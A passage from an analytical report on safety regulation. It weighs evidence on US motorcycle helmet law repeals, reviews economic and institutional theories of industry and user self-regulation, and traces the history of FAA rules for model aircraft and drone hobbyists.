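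The death rate among riders in crashes is more informative because it does not depend on how much people rode. It rose by 26 percent. If helmets of every kind cut the risk of death by 37 percent, the usual American estimate, the fall in helmet use should have raised this rate by about 28 percent. If only helmets that meet the federal standard protect riders, the expected rise is about 9 percent. So either the substandard helmets gave some protection, or something else also made crashes deadlier. Ulmer and Northrup list alcohol, speed and changes in who was riding as possible causes.

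The hospital records give more direct evidence of the effect of helmets. Extra riding should increase all kinds of injury by similar amounts. Total admissions of motorcyclists rose by 40 percent, not far above the growth in registrations, but admissions for head injuries rose by more than 80 percent.

The insurance condition did little to protect the public from these costs. Fewer than a quarter of the riders admitted with head injuries had charges below $10,000. Charities and public programmes such as Medicaid received about a fifth of the bills, and another 16 percent of patients had too little insurance or none.

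Stolzenberg and D'Alessio (2003), however, concluded in *Born to Be Wild* that the repeal had made little observable difference to deaths or serious injuries. They analysed monthly crash data from 1986 to 2001, using riders under 21 as a control group because the law still applied to them. But helmet use fell among younger riders too, so the comparison can't isolate the repeal's effect. Before the repeal, 26 percent of the under-21s killed were not wearing a helmet. Afterwards 45 percent were not, and the number killed rose from 35 in three years to 101. Stolzenberg and D'Alessio also had only 18 months of data after the repeal. The average death rate per registered motorcycle among riders aged 21 and over was 11 percent higher in those months, which they attributed to random fluctuation.

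### Other states

Four other states had repealed their laws shortly before Florida. In the three full years after each repeal, deaths rose by 23 percent in Arkansas, 52 percent in Texas, 99 percent in Kentucky and 130 percent in Louisiana. After allowing for registrations, Ulmer and Northrup found a significant effect in every state except Arkansas. Pennsylvania's deaths rose from 134 in 2002, the year before its repeal, to 205 in 2005, according to *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*. Those are raw counts, and changes in riding may explain much of the increase.

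Louisiana provides some evidence for the sceptics. It restored its universal helmet law in 2004, but *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries* notes that its death rate did not return to the level before the repeal. Something besides the law must have changed.

The effects of Michigan's partial repeal in 2012 are also less clear than those of Florida's. *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries* lists it among the repeals after which studies found more deaths and hospital admissions. Carter and colleagues compared the state's crash and trauma records before and after the change and found more head injuries but no increase in the proportion of crash victims who died. Both findings could be right. In 2023, observers saw helmets on 94 percent of riders in states with universal laws and 72 percent elsewhere, according to IIHS's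 *All-rider motorcycle helmet laws*. If helmets cut the risk of death by 37 percent, a drop of that size would raise deaths by about 12 percent, which is easy to miss in one state over a year or two.

### How the estimate of 22,058 deaths works

The most widely quoted figure on helmet laws comes from *The human cost of allowing unhelmeted motorcycling in the United States* (Teoh, 2025). Teoh, a statistician at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, estimated that 22,058 fewer motorcyclists would have died between 1976 and 2022 if every state had had a universal helmet law throughout. That is 11 percent of all motorcyclists killed in those years.

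Nobody can identify the 22,058 people, because the number comes from comparing the real world with an imagined one. Teoh began with the riders killed each year, divided into those who wore helmets and those who did not. Helmeted riders are less likely to die, so they are a smaller share of the dead than of all riders. If a helmet cuts the risk of death by 37 percent, and *s* is the helmeted share of the dead, then a simple version of the correction is

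share of all riders wearing helmets = *s* ÷ (*s* + 0.63 × (1 − *s*)).

Suppose that 1,000 riders die in states without a universal law and that 387 of them were wearing helmets. The formula implies that about half of all riders there wore one. The next step is to ask how many would have died if helmet use had been as high as under a universal law:

deaths with the law = actual deaths × (1 − 0.37 × use with the law) ÷ (1 − 0.37 × actual use).

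In an email to the magazine Ultimate Motorcycling, Teoh put helmet use at roughly 90 percent with a universal law and 50 percent without. At those rates, a universal law would cut 1,000 deaths to about 818, or by 18 percent. The national reduction is only 11 percent because many of the deaths were in states that already had universal laws. Teoh repeated the calculation for each year with that year's rate of helmet use. The estimated number of lives that universal laws would have saved ranged from 182 in 1976 to 673 in 2021, according to IIHS's *Lax helmet laws have killed more than 20,000 motorcyclists, study shows* (2024).

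The calculation assumes that helmets were equally protective for 47 years, that people would have ridden just as much under a universal law, and that riders with and without helmets were equally likely to have a serious crash. If riders without helmets drink more or ride faster, they will be overrepresented among the dead, and the formula will overestimate how many people ride without helmets. Their crashes may also be so violent that a helmet would help them less than average. Some would have complied with a law by wearing a substandard helmet, as a third of Florida's riders did in 1998.

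For these reasons, 22,058 is a rough figure, but studies comparing actual deaths before and after a change in the law give similar results. *Differences in outcomes of mandatory motorcycle helmet legislation by country income level*, a meta-analysis, found that the odds of death were 22 percent lower after high-income countries or regions introduced helmet laws, with a confidence interval from 9 to 34 percent. The 18 percent in the worked example is well within that range.

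Ultimate Motorcycling's *"Unhelmeted" Study Claims 22k Motorcycle Deaths* (2024) objected that Teoh had counted deaths from causes such as chest injuries and blood loss together with deaths from head injuries. The objection fails because the 37 percent figure for helmet effectiveness is an average reduction in deaths from all causes. It is much lower than the 69 percent reduction in head injuries partly because helmets don't prevent chest injuries. Counting only deaths from head injuries would require a higher effectiveness figure.

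### The riders' replies

Riders' groups answer that preventing crashes should come first. This is reasonable in principle, since a rider who never crashes avoids broken legs and chest injuries as well as head injuries, but a state can act on it only with a measure that prevents crashes. Even if the graduates of a voluntary course would otherwise account for half of all rider deaths, a generous assumption, the course would have to cut deaths among them by 36 percent to match the 18 percent reduction from a universal helmet law. No study described here shows a lasting effect close to that size.

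Antilock brakes fit the riders' argument better than training does. They can prevent a crash by keeping the wheels from locking during hard braking, and they work whether or not the rider is careful or well taught. IIHS and HLDI petitioned federal regulators in November 2023 to require them on all new motorcycles, arguing that a mandate would save lives. Where the brakes are optional, the buyers who pay for them may be more careful riders, so evidence from those motorcycles needs the same caution as evidence about voluntary courses. A mandate would also take years to reach most of the motorcycles on the road. A group that puts crash prevention first still has good reason to support one, but none of the alternatives to helmet laws that the American Motorcyclist Association proposed in 2021 involved changing the motorcycle itself.

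The complaint that researchers measure riding poorly is partly right. Most of the repeal studies used registrations, but a registered motorcycle may go unridden all year. Nationally, registrations rose by about 29 percent between 1998 and 2002, while the average distance each motorcycle travelled fell from 2,645 miles to 1,909. This is a serious problem for raw counts like Pennsylvania's, but it does not affect the death rate among riders in crashes or the contrast between head injuries and other injuries. Correcting for it might even weaken the riders' case. If Florida's motorcycles also covered fewer miles each, riding grew by less than registrations did, and the repeal accounts for more of the extra deaths. Ulmer and Northrup thought it unlikely that Florida had followed the national pattern, but no reliable state figures exist.

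None of this evidence refutes the argument that adults may choose whether to wear a helmet, because that argument does not depend on helmets being useless or on training courses being effective. But the argument does not cover the teenagers in Florida who stopped wearing helmets when the adults did. The Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Recommendation Regarding Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws* (2014) concluded that universal laws are substantially more effective than laws covering only some riders. A state that leaves the choice to adults therefore needs a better way than an age limit to keep young riders in helmets.

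## Theories of self-regulation under threat of law, 1990–2010

American riders' groups won most of what they asked of legislators, although no study showed that the training they recommended could replace the laws they opposed. Between 1990 and 2010, scholars explained how such bargains come about and why only some groups keep their side. Most of this work concerns companies, farmers or fishing communities, so it applies only partly to hobbyists.

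### Doing just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, assume that consumers will campaign for a law only if it would benefit them by more than the time and money the campaign takes. Firms that expect a campaign can prevent it by restraining themselves first. They can do less than the law would require, as long as the remaining benefit of a law is too small to justify a campaign.

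The idea comes from the economics of competition, in which an established company may keep a newcomer out by making entry unprofitable. That normally hurts the newcomer, but in politics firms deter their opponents by making them better off.

An invented example shows how heading off a law with voluntary measures can turn out well or badly. Suppose a law would remove harm worth 60 and cost the group 15 to obey. A campaign for the law costs 10 and is certain to succeed. If the campaigners suffer all of the harm, the group can prevent a campaign by voluntarily removing 51, because the law would then add only 9. If the campaigners suffer a third of the harm and the rest falls on people who never organize, the group needs to remove only 33. The law would remove another 27, but the campaigners' share of that would again be 9.

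| | Case 1: law | Case 1: voluntary measure | Case 2: law | Case 2: voluntary measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 60 | 51 | 60 | 33 |
| Campaigners' benefit, less campaign costs | 50 | 51 | 10 | 11 |
| Benefit to other people | 0 | 0 | 40 | 22 |
| Cost to the group | 15 | 12 | 15 | 7 |
| Total benefit less costs | 35 | 39 | 35 | 26 |

Everyone gains in the first case. The public gives up 9 units of protection, but getting them would have cost 13 in campaigning and compliance. In the second case, the campaigners and the group still gain, and nobody else has a say. The people who never organized lose 18, and the total falls by 9. This voluntary measure displaces a better rule, though it is not a deflection, since it removes more than half the harm that the law would have removed.

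The group can offer less if the campaign might fail. If the campaign had an even chance of success, removing 40 would be enough in the first case, and if the chance were below one in six, the group would not have to offer anything. Making campaigns more expensive has a similar effect. For example, the 1998 ban on lobbying by federal road-safety officials took away an ally of helmet-law supporters, so riders' groups had less reason to offer anything.

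Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory by using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that firms released less toxic material when membership increased, as the theory predicts. But membership is an imperfect measure, because where more people join conservation groups, a firm's customers and employees may also care more about pollution, and the firm might respond to them even if no law were likely.

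The example also assumes that campaigners know how much harm the voluntary measure will remove. If the group promises to reduce harm by 51 but reduces it by only 10, they may still decide not to campaign. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest this is a real danger, because just reading about a voluntary programme weakened people's support for strict rules.

### Why members keep costly rules

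A group that promises to regulate itself must still get its members to comply. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three obstacles. Adverse selection occurs when the worst performers join to hide behind the group's good reputation. Moral hazard occurs when members adopt the rules on paper but don't follow them. Free riding occurs when others stay outside the group but still enjoy the benefits.

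The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups need penalties to overcome free riding. Small groups may manage without them if one or two members value the common benefit enough to pay for it themselves. In the chemical industry, a company as large as DuPont has so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it gains from a clean-up even if smaller firms contribute nothing.

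In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource are trapped into overusing it and that outsiders must impose a solution. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had solved this problem. She collected case studies of irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and pastures, including some where the users had governed themselves for centuries. She describes her method in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009). She first looked for specific rules that the successful groups shared and, after weeks of work, found none. She then looked for more general features that separated the successes from the failures, and in 1990 she published eight of them as "design principles".

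Ostrom's first principle is clear boundaries, both around the resource and around the people entitled to use it. Without them, a member who uses less may just leave more for outsiders. People also need to know where the boundaries are. In one farming community beside Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, almost 80 percent of the farmers surveyed knew nothing about the reserve or its limits.

The group also needs monitors who are users themselves or answer to users. Ostrom found that many people will follow a burdensome rule if they believe most others do too, and monitoring gives them reason to believe it. A study of 130 forests in a dozen countries found that local people with a recognized right to harvest were more likely to monitor one another, and that forests were in better condition where people did so.

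A third principle is that penalties should start small and rise with repetition or seriousness. This puzzled Ostrom, who had spent 15 years studying police departments and knew the economic argument that a penalty must outweigh the gain from the offence. In many of the lasting systems, the first penalty was smaller than the gain from breaking the rule. She concluded that it worked mainly by informing the offender that someone had noticed and reassuring everyone else that violators get caught, without driving away a person who had made an honest mistake.

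The other principles are that benefits should match contributions, that most users should have a say in changing the rules, that disputes should have a quick and cheap local forum, that the government should accept the group's right to organize, and that large systems should consist of smaller, nested ones. One of Ostrom's students reviewed 33 later papers that examined the principles and found that 24 supported them moderately or strongly and five counted against them. Some critics objected that she had left out conditions such as small size and active leadership. She replied that those conditions help explain why users organize, whereas her principles concern why their arrangements last.

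### The enforcement pyramid

In Ostrom's account, the group penalises its own members. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, asked what the state should do while a group regulates itself. They proposed a pyramid. At the base, where most regulatory activity should take place, an official tries to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, the official sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. Officials move back down when the firm starts to cooperate.

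This approach rests on Braithwaite's interviews with executives and his observation of inspections in mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Some managers obeyed only when it was profitable. Others took expensive measures that no one would have forced them to take, because they thought the measures were right or because the law required them. The first kind of manager will exploit a regulator who relies entirely on persuasion. A regulator who relies on punishment will insult the second kind and may provoke organized resistance. Since the same person can behave in both ways at different times, the regulator has to begin cooperatively and be ready to change approach.

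Intermediate penalties matter as much as the most severe one. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, and broadcasters know this. Without rising penalties, a firm may also benefit from delaying, because officials who negotiate over compliance tend to make concessions.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base. Above it is "enforced self-regulation", under which firms write their own rules, and the state approves the rules and steps in if the firms fail to enforce them. Ordinary regulation comes next, first with discretionary penalties and then with automatic ones. If an industry knows the government is willing to move up this pyramid, its trade association has a reason to discipline free riders.

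Ayres and Braithwaite also claimed that tougher penalties at the top of an enforcement pyramid make cooperation more likely at the bottom, but their evidence was weak. A study of 96 Australian agencies had identified a group that had enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks, but hardly ever used them. They acknowledged that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later rejected the claim as a general theory, on the ground that nonviolent resistance to governments has succeeded twice as often as armed struggle. That is a good reason not to put violence at the top of a pyramid, but it has little bearing on fines or licences.

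Ayres and Braithwaite warned that self-regulation becomes less likely if governments "lop the tops off the enforcement pyramids". Congress did something similar in 1976 when it removed the main financial penalties behind helmet laws, and riders' groups took on few duties afterwards. This is weak evidence for the warning, since the groups had taken on few duties before 1976 either.

The pyramid can also fail when the regulator becomes too close to the people it regulates. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that money will corrupt the relationship unless a third party takes part. Hospitals and insurers tried to fill this role in the helmet disputes, but they had no formal power to compel officials to act.

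### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry provided a large test of self-regulation without penalties. Between 1980 and 1990, a period that included the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless firms hurt careful ones too. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, found such codes only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

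Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check their reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

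King and Lenox studied federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. This improved on earlier studies, which had added up a company's emissions without allowing for what it made.

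Large and well-known firms were more likely to belong to the programme, as Olson's theory would suggest, and so were firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business. These dirtier members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but few firms joined or left during the period, so this test could not reveal much. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, and much weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

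The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among firms outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the firms that had not joined. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. An industry spokesman replied that the association had since replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outsiders would verify.

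King and Lenox attribute the weak results to the fact that the chemical firms shared a reputation. Pollution hurt the firms only if it damaged that reputation, whereas a fisherman who breaks the rules of a fishery leaves fewer fish for everyone, including himself. A trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what the public believes, even if they go on polluting. Any group that regulates itself to head off a law is similarly tempted to improve its image without changing its conduct, because its immediate need is the confidence of legislators.

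The nuclear power industry appears to have done better than the chemical industry. Joseph Rees studied the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The industry had fewer companies and less competition among them, and its institute could turn to a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice disclosed its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox infer that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders with the power to punish. This is plausible, although the comparison rests on two industries that differed in many other ways.

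### Promises made under an explicit threat

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when organizations that commit to regulating themselves follow through. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, and looks for improvement in both compliance practices and results.

Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

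The finding about explicit threats need not contradict Maxwell and colleagues, because the two studies deal with different stages of a bargain. A threat can make a group more willing to offer something but also make the offer less reliable, because some of those who accept it only want the threat to go away. This also fits Braithwaite's observation that managers resent being treated as people who respond only to punishment. However, selection may explain part of the pattern, since regulators tend to threaten organizations that are already in trouble, and volunteers may have been better run from the start. This explanation is hard to rule out because Short and Toffel's data come from real facilities rather than an experiment.

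User groups make counter-proposals when they already face a possible ban or mandate, which appears to be the less promising situation. But a facility facing sanctions risks punishment for its own conduct, while hobbyists facing a new law may have done nothing wrong and may not feel accused. If the finding also applies to hobbyists, officials who accept a counter-proposal should keep inspecting the group's conduct rather than rely on repeating the threat.

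### Where user groups differ from firms

A trade association knows which companies are in its industry. Responsible Care had about 160 members by 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the facilities King and Lenox studied. User groups usually have open entry, since anyone can buy a motorcycle or download a model without joining anything. This makes Ostrom's first principle very difficult to satisfy. Users also rarely have a member like DuPont that would gain by paying for everyone. A manufacturer may do this, as motorcycle makers did with rider training, but then the measure also has to suit the manufacturer.

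User groups have no licence to revoke and can do little more than expel a member, so the upper levels of the pyramid belong to the government, which can use them only if it has some power over individual users. Tax authorities have this power. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, applies the pyramid to taxpayers, most of whom comply after persuasion and education because they know coercion is possible. But a tax authority has records of the people it deals with, while a hobby group may not even know how many people take part.

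Most user groups also rely on volunteers to enforce their rules. Self-regulation can still work this way. In some of the systems described in Ingram and Hong, users took turns as monitors, and in others they paid monitors from a common fund. But those users shared a canal or a forest and could see what their neighbours were doing, which volunteers in an online community usually cannot do.

Motorcyclists and other users who can be hurt by their own mistakes have one advantage over chemical companies in regulating themselves. They may suffer if they break a good rule, as a fisherman may if he ignores a catch limit.

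All of these differences affect coverage, the share of the total harm that comes from people a measure reaches. When coverage is low, a club's promise can lead to more accidents. Suppose a hobby has 1,000 users and 100 accidents a year, with 900 careful users causing 10 of the accidents and 100 reckless users causing the other 90. A club that enrols all the careful users can truthfully tell a legislator that it represents 90 percent of the hobby. If its rules halve its members' accidents, the total falls only to 95, and even perfect rules would only bring it down to 90. If the legislator drops a planned law because of the club's promise, and the reckless users then cause 96 accidents instead of 90, the total rises to 101 even with members' accidents halved.

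The club would prevent slightly more accidents with a weaker rule if it could persuade a third of the reckless users to accept it. That third causes 30 accidents, so a rule that cut their accidents by a fifth would prevent six instead of five. But Short and Toffel's finding about facilities with poor records suggests that reckless users are the least likely to keep such a promise.

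## Model aircraft and drone flyers gain and lose self-rule, 1981–2026

In 2012, the US Congress barred the aviation regulator from making new rules for model aircraft flyers as long as they followed their own rules. Few user groups have won as much from a legislature. Congress removed the protection in 2018. By then, most people who flew small aircraft for fun belonged to no national organization, and many had bought a ready-made drone.

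The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began with voluntary advice. Its one-page circular, *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981), asked modellers to fly away from populated areas, test a model before showing it to spectators, stay below 400 feet, tell an airport if they flew within three miles of it, and give way to full-size aircraft. Officials thought modellers generally cared about safety and used good judgement.

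### The ultralight bargain

In 1982 the FAA made a more explicit bargain with people who flew ultralights, single-seat craft that had developed from hang gliders. It had issued only advice on hang gliders in 1974, but enthusiasts then added engines, and some craft could climb above 10,000 feet. In March 1981 an aeroplane flew between two unlit ultralights at night near a runway in Florida. The FAA proposed a rule that summer, saying that the clubs' efforts to police themselves had not achieved adequate voluntary compliance.

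The United States Hang Gliding Association objected, citing its own safety programme. The FAA replied in the preamble to the final rule, which Carpenter (2015) reprints in *PREAMBLE Part 103-Ultralight Vehicles Operating Requirements*. The agency agreed that the programme had worked at the association's launch sites, particularly in protecting participants. But the association had no legal power to protect anyone else, membership was voluntary, and hang gliding magazines were reporting flights into clouds and low over crowds.

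The rule restricted where and when ultralights could fly, but did not require pilots to hold a licence or owners to register their craft. The FAA left those jobs to the flyers, expected them to set up programmes promptly, and warned that it might regulate further if this approach failed. *The Ultralight Vehicle* (1984), an FAA circular for flyers, added that the safety record would be the most important factor in deciding whether more rules were necessary.

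The FAA justified this restraint on the grounds that the aircraft had only one seat. It assumed that someone who chose to fly alone in an uncertified craft understood the danger, as a scuba diver does, whereas a passenger would probably think the pilot was qualified.

A foundation attached to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association set up a voluntary programme for pilot competence and registration, and a manufacturers' association wrote voluntary airworthiness standards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, thought both were good enough to serve as legal minimums. Between March 1983 and September 1984, the board investigated 177 ultralight accidents, in which 93 people died. In many of those that began with a loss of control, the operator had little experience of that model. In *Safety Recommendation(s) A-85-11 through -14* (1985), the board called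 participation in the voluntary programmes "extremely low" and urged the FAA to make pilot certificates, registration and airworthiness standards compulsory.

There was less evidence of danger to other people. Four in five accidents damaged no property, and most seemed to happen where they posed no threat to controlled air traffic. But the board reviewed 34 incidents from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and 30 were near collisions or other dangerous conflicts with aircraft. Sixteen of the 34 reports came in the 21 months after the rule took effect, compared with 18 in the previous four and a half years. The higher rate doesn't prove that self-regulation had failed, because the sport was growing quickly and these reports are voluntary, but it isn't evidence that flyers had become more careful either.

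The FAA did not adopt the board's recommendations for true ultralights, whose pilots still need no licence, but self-regulation ended for heavier and two-seat craft. The FAA had granted several organizations exemptions so that instructors could teach in two-seaters, but by 2002 a growing number of craft were flying outside the rules because they were too heavy or had a second seat. The weight limit had also become a safety problem, since new safety equipment could push a craft over 254 pounds.

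In *Certification of Aircraft and Airmen for the Operation of Light-Sport Aircraft* (2002), the FAA counted 36 accidents and 51 deaths in these heavier craft between 1995 and 2001, and concluded that the craft needed permanent regulation. The final rule, published under the same title in the Federal Register (2004), created a category with certificates for both pilots and aircraft. The training exemptions were to expire on January 31, 2008.

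Many people in the sport had asked for this rule. The Experimental Aircraft Association expected it to make owning and flying a light aircraft cheaper, and manufacturers expected it to attract customers. The United States Ultralight Association (USUA, 2002) defended its programme, which had processed more than 15,000 pilot and vehicle registrations in 20 years and taught and tested more than 150,000 people. If both figures are right, most of those who took lessons never registered, and some of the lessons may have been little more than passenger rides.

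### Clubs, a code and insurance

Model aircraft flyers had a stronger organization. The Academy of Model Aeronautics dates from 1936, and in 2015 it represented about 180,000 modellers in 2,400 clubs. Its safety code covered many of the same topics as the FAA's advice. It required members to give way to full-size aircraft, avoid flying over unprotected people, and put a name and address or an Academy number on the model. But the FAA recommended staying below 400 feet everywhere, while the Academy's code applied that limit only near airports, and members with gliders or large aerobatic models often flew higher.

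Insurance gave flyers a reason to follow the code. Academy membership came with liability cover, in recent years up to $2.5 million, which paid out after any household policy. Clubs could also arrange cover for the owner of their flying field. This gave farmers and towns that lent land a reason to prefer Academy clubs, and a club that tolerated dangerous flying could lose its field.

Club members could also see who was breaking the rules and send home a flyer who ignored a warning. These conditions resemble the ones Ostrom found in lasting fisheries and irrigation systems. The Academy cited nearly eight decades of safe flying, but it is hard to say how safe these conditions made the hobby. Nobody counts model flights, so there is no accident rate to compare with that of other flyers.

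### Section 336

Around 2010 the FAA was preparing its first general rule for small unmanned aircraft, and the Academy feared the rule would restrict models too. The Academy lobbied for an exemption and got one in Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, which forbade the FAA to make "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that met certain conditions. The State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases Updated Model Aircraft Guidance* lists several of them. The flight had to be strictly for hobby or recreation, and the flyer had to follow community-based safety guidelines "within the programming of a nationwide community-based organization". The model had to give way to crewed aircraft and could weigh no more than 55 pounds unless such an organization had approved it. The flyer also had to notify any airport within five miles before flying.

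The FAA could still punish anyone who endangered other aircraft, for instance with a fine, but it could not impose milder requirements, such as registration, that would have helped it find the offender. Congress had kept the severe penalties at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid but removed much of the middle.

Congress also left it unclear whether flyers had to join an organization to be within its programming, and which organizations qualified, though the Academy was the obvious candidate. The FAA was slow to adjust its own advice. In September 2015 it finally published the notice *Advisory Circular 91-57 Model Aircraft Operating Standards (June 9, 1981)* (2015), which explained that parts of the 1981 circular conflicted with Section 336.

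### Buyers who joined no club

Less than a year after the law passed, the Chinese manufacturer DJI began selling the Phantom, a small four-rotor drone that was ready to fly out of the box. Traditional modellers often spent weeks building an aircraft, then needed a runway and an instructor, which were easiest to find at a club. A Phantom could take off from a garden and hover by itself using satellite positioning, so its owner didn't need a club and might never hear of the safety code.

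In 2014 the Academy tried to reach these buyers through an education campaign called Know Before You Fly, which it started with the FAA and a trade association for unmanned vehicles. By the following September, six manufacturers and distributors had agreed to put the campaign's brochures in their packaging. The Academy also wanted the FAA to enforce existing rules more aggressively against careless flyers, and complained that the agency had levied very few fines. Neither part of this counter-proposal placed new demands on the Academy's members.

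Some members would have gone further. A reader who commented under the Academy of Model Aeronautics' *AMA Responds to the FAA's Drone Sighting Report* (2015) suggested that shops refuse to sell a drone to anyone without an Academy number. Another reader objected to any government requirement that people pay dues to a private organization with no competitors. The suggested sales rule would have solved the Academy's free-rider problem, but it would also have turned a voluntary club into a licensing authority.

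### Counting near misses

In August 2015 the FAA announced that pilots' reports of "close calls" with drones had risen sharply, and soon afterwards released 764 records. In *A Closer Look at the FAA's Drone Data*, the Academy of Model Aeronautics (2015) reviewed each one and found only 27 that explicitly described a near miss or near collision. Some of the records involved military drones, and others probably did not involve drones. One pilot had reported an object that "resembled a dog". Several sightings were above 20,000 feet, higher than ordinary consumer drones can reach.

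*Drone Sightings and Close Encounters* (2015), a report by Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, reached a very different result. It covered a larger collection of incidents, including many of the same ones, and classed more than a third as close encounters.

| | Academy of Model Aeronautics | Center for the Study of the Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reports examined | 764 (November 2014 to August 2015) | 921 (December 2013 to September 2015) |
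| What counted as dangerous | The record explicitly called it a near miss or near collision | The drone met the FAA's definition of a near midair collision, or came close enough for a possible collision |
| Reports that met that test | 27 (3.5%) | about 327 (35.5%) |
| Pilot took evasive action | 10 | 28 |

The gap comes mostly from how each group treated incomplete records. The Academy counted a near miss only if someone had written those words, and in 47 percent of its records nobody had noted whether the pilot took evasive action. The Bard researchers relied on distances that pilots had estimated at speed, which can be badly wrong. So the Academy's figure is probably too low, and the researchers' may be too high. The Academy was right that the FAA should not have called all the reports close calls, and the agency soon changed its wording to "possible encounters".

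The Academy of Model Aeronautics was less careful with the next batch of sightings. It wrote in *An Analysis of the FAA's March 2016 UAS Sightings* (2016) that sightings appeared to be declining while sales soared. But the new batch averaged 3.5 sightings a day (582 in 164 days), up from 2.7 in the first. Any decline within the period ran from late summer into winter, when people fly less. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Analysis of New Drone Incident Reports* again classed just over a third of the new incidents as close encounters.

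More than 90 percent of the incidents in the Bard researchers' first study happened above 400 feet, and most were within five miles of an airport. This suggests that the drones pilots noticed were often being flown against safety advice. The figures do not show how common such flights were, because airline pilots are unlikely to see a drone hovering at 100 feet over a park.

By May 2017 the FAA had released another 1,270 reports. General Aviation News' *As drone sales soar majority of reports remain simple sightings* (2017) noted that the agency had still not confirmed a collision between a civilian drone and a civilian aircraft. The Academy found the lack of confirmed collisions encouraging, but four months later a drone hit an Army helicopter over New York.

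### Registration and *Taylor v. Huerta*

From December 21, 2015, the FAA required owners to register any model or drone that weighed more than 250 grams and flew outdoors. They had to give a name and address, pay $5 and mark each aircraft with a number. The Academy argued that the FAA should accept membership in place of registration because its members already put an Academy number on their models, but the FAA made no exception for them.

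John Taylor, a hobbyist from near Washington, challenged the rule in court and represented himself. A federal appeals court ruled in his favor in *Taylor v. Huerta* in May 2017. The FAA had argued that the law had always required every aircraft to register, so it was only ending its past leniency towards models. The court found that the FAA had never applied registration to models, so this was a new rule, which Section 336 prohibited. The judges accepted that registration might well improve safety, but said that Congress would have to change the law.

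Congress restored registration that December in a defence bill. Section 336 had suspended the requirement for about seven months, and the New York collision happened during that gap. Registration would probably not have prevented it, because a registered pilot can still fly a drone out of sight.

### The 2018 replacement

By 2018 airlines, airline pilots and commercial drone companies were urging Congress to give the FAA more power over recreational flyers. The drone companies wanted to send drones on deliveries and inspections, which would be difficult in airspace full of aircraft nobody could identify. That October Congress repealed Section 336.

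The replacement, *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft* (49 U.S.C. 44809), exempts recreational flyers from the ordinary drone rules, which require a pilot's certificate, only if they meet eight conditions. Several resemble the old ones, including flying for recreation, keeping the aircraft within sight and giving way to crewed aircraft. But flyers must now register, pass a safety test, get permission before flying in controlled airspace near airports, and generally stay below 400 feet elsewhere. They must also follow safety guidelines that a community-based organization has developed in coordination with the FAA. The FAA may also make general rules on registration, remote identification and safety that bind recreational flyers.

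Clubs regained some self-rule in May 2024, when Congress told the FAA to create a process for approving fixed flying sites, where people can fly above 400 feet with permission. Congress also allowed models of 55 pounds or more at those sites if they meet standards that an organization has written and the FAA has approved.

The FAA now recognizes four organizations: the Academy, the First Person View Freedom Coalition, the Flite Test Community Association and STEM+C Inc. Flyers can choose any of their codes. The FAA's *Exception for Limited Recreational Operations of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) advises flyers to be ready to tell an inspector or a police officer which code they are using, but they do not have to join the organization that wrote it.

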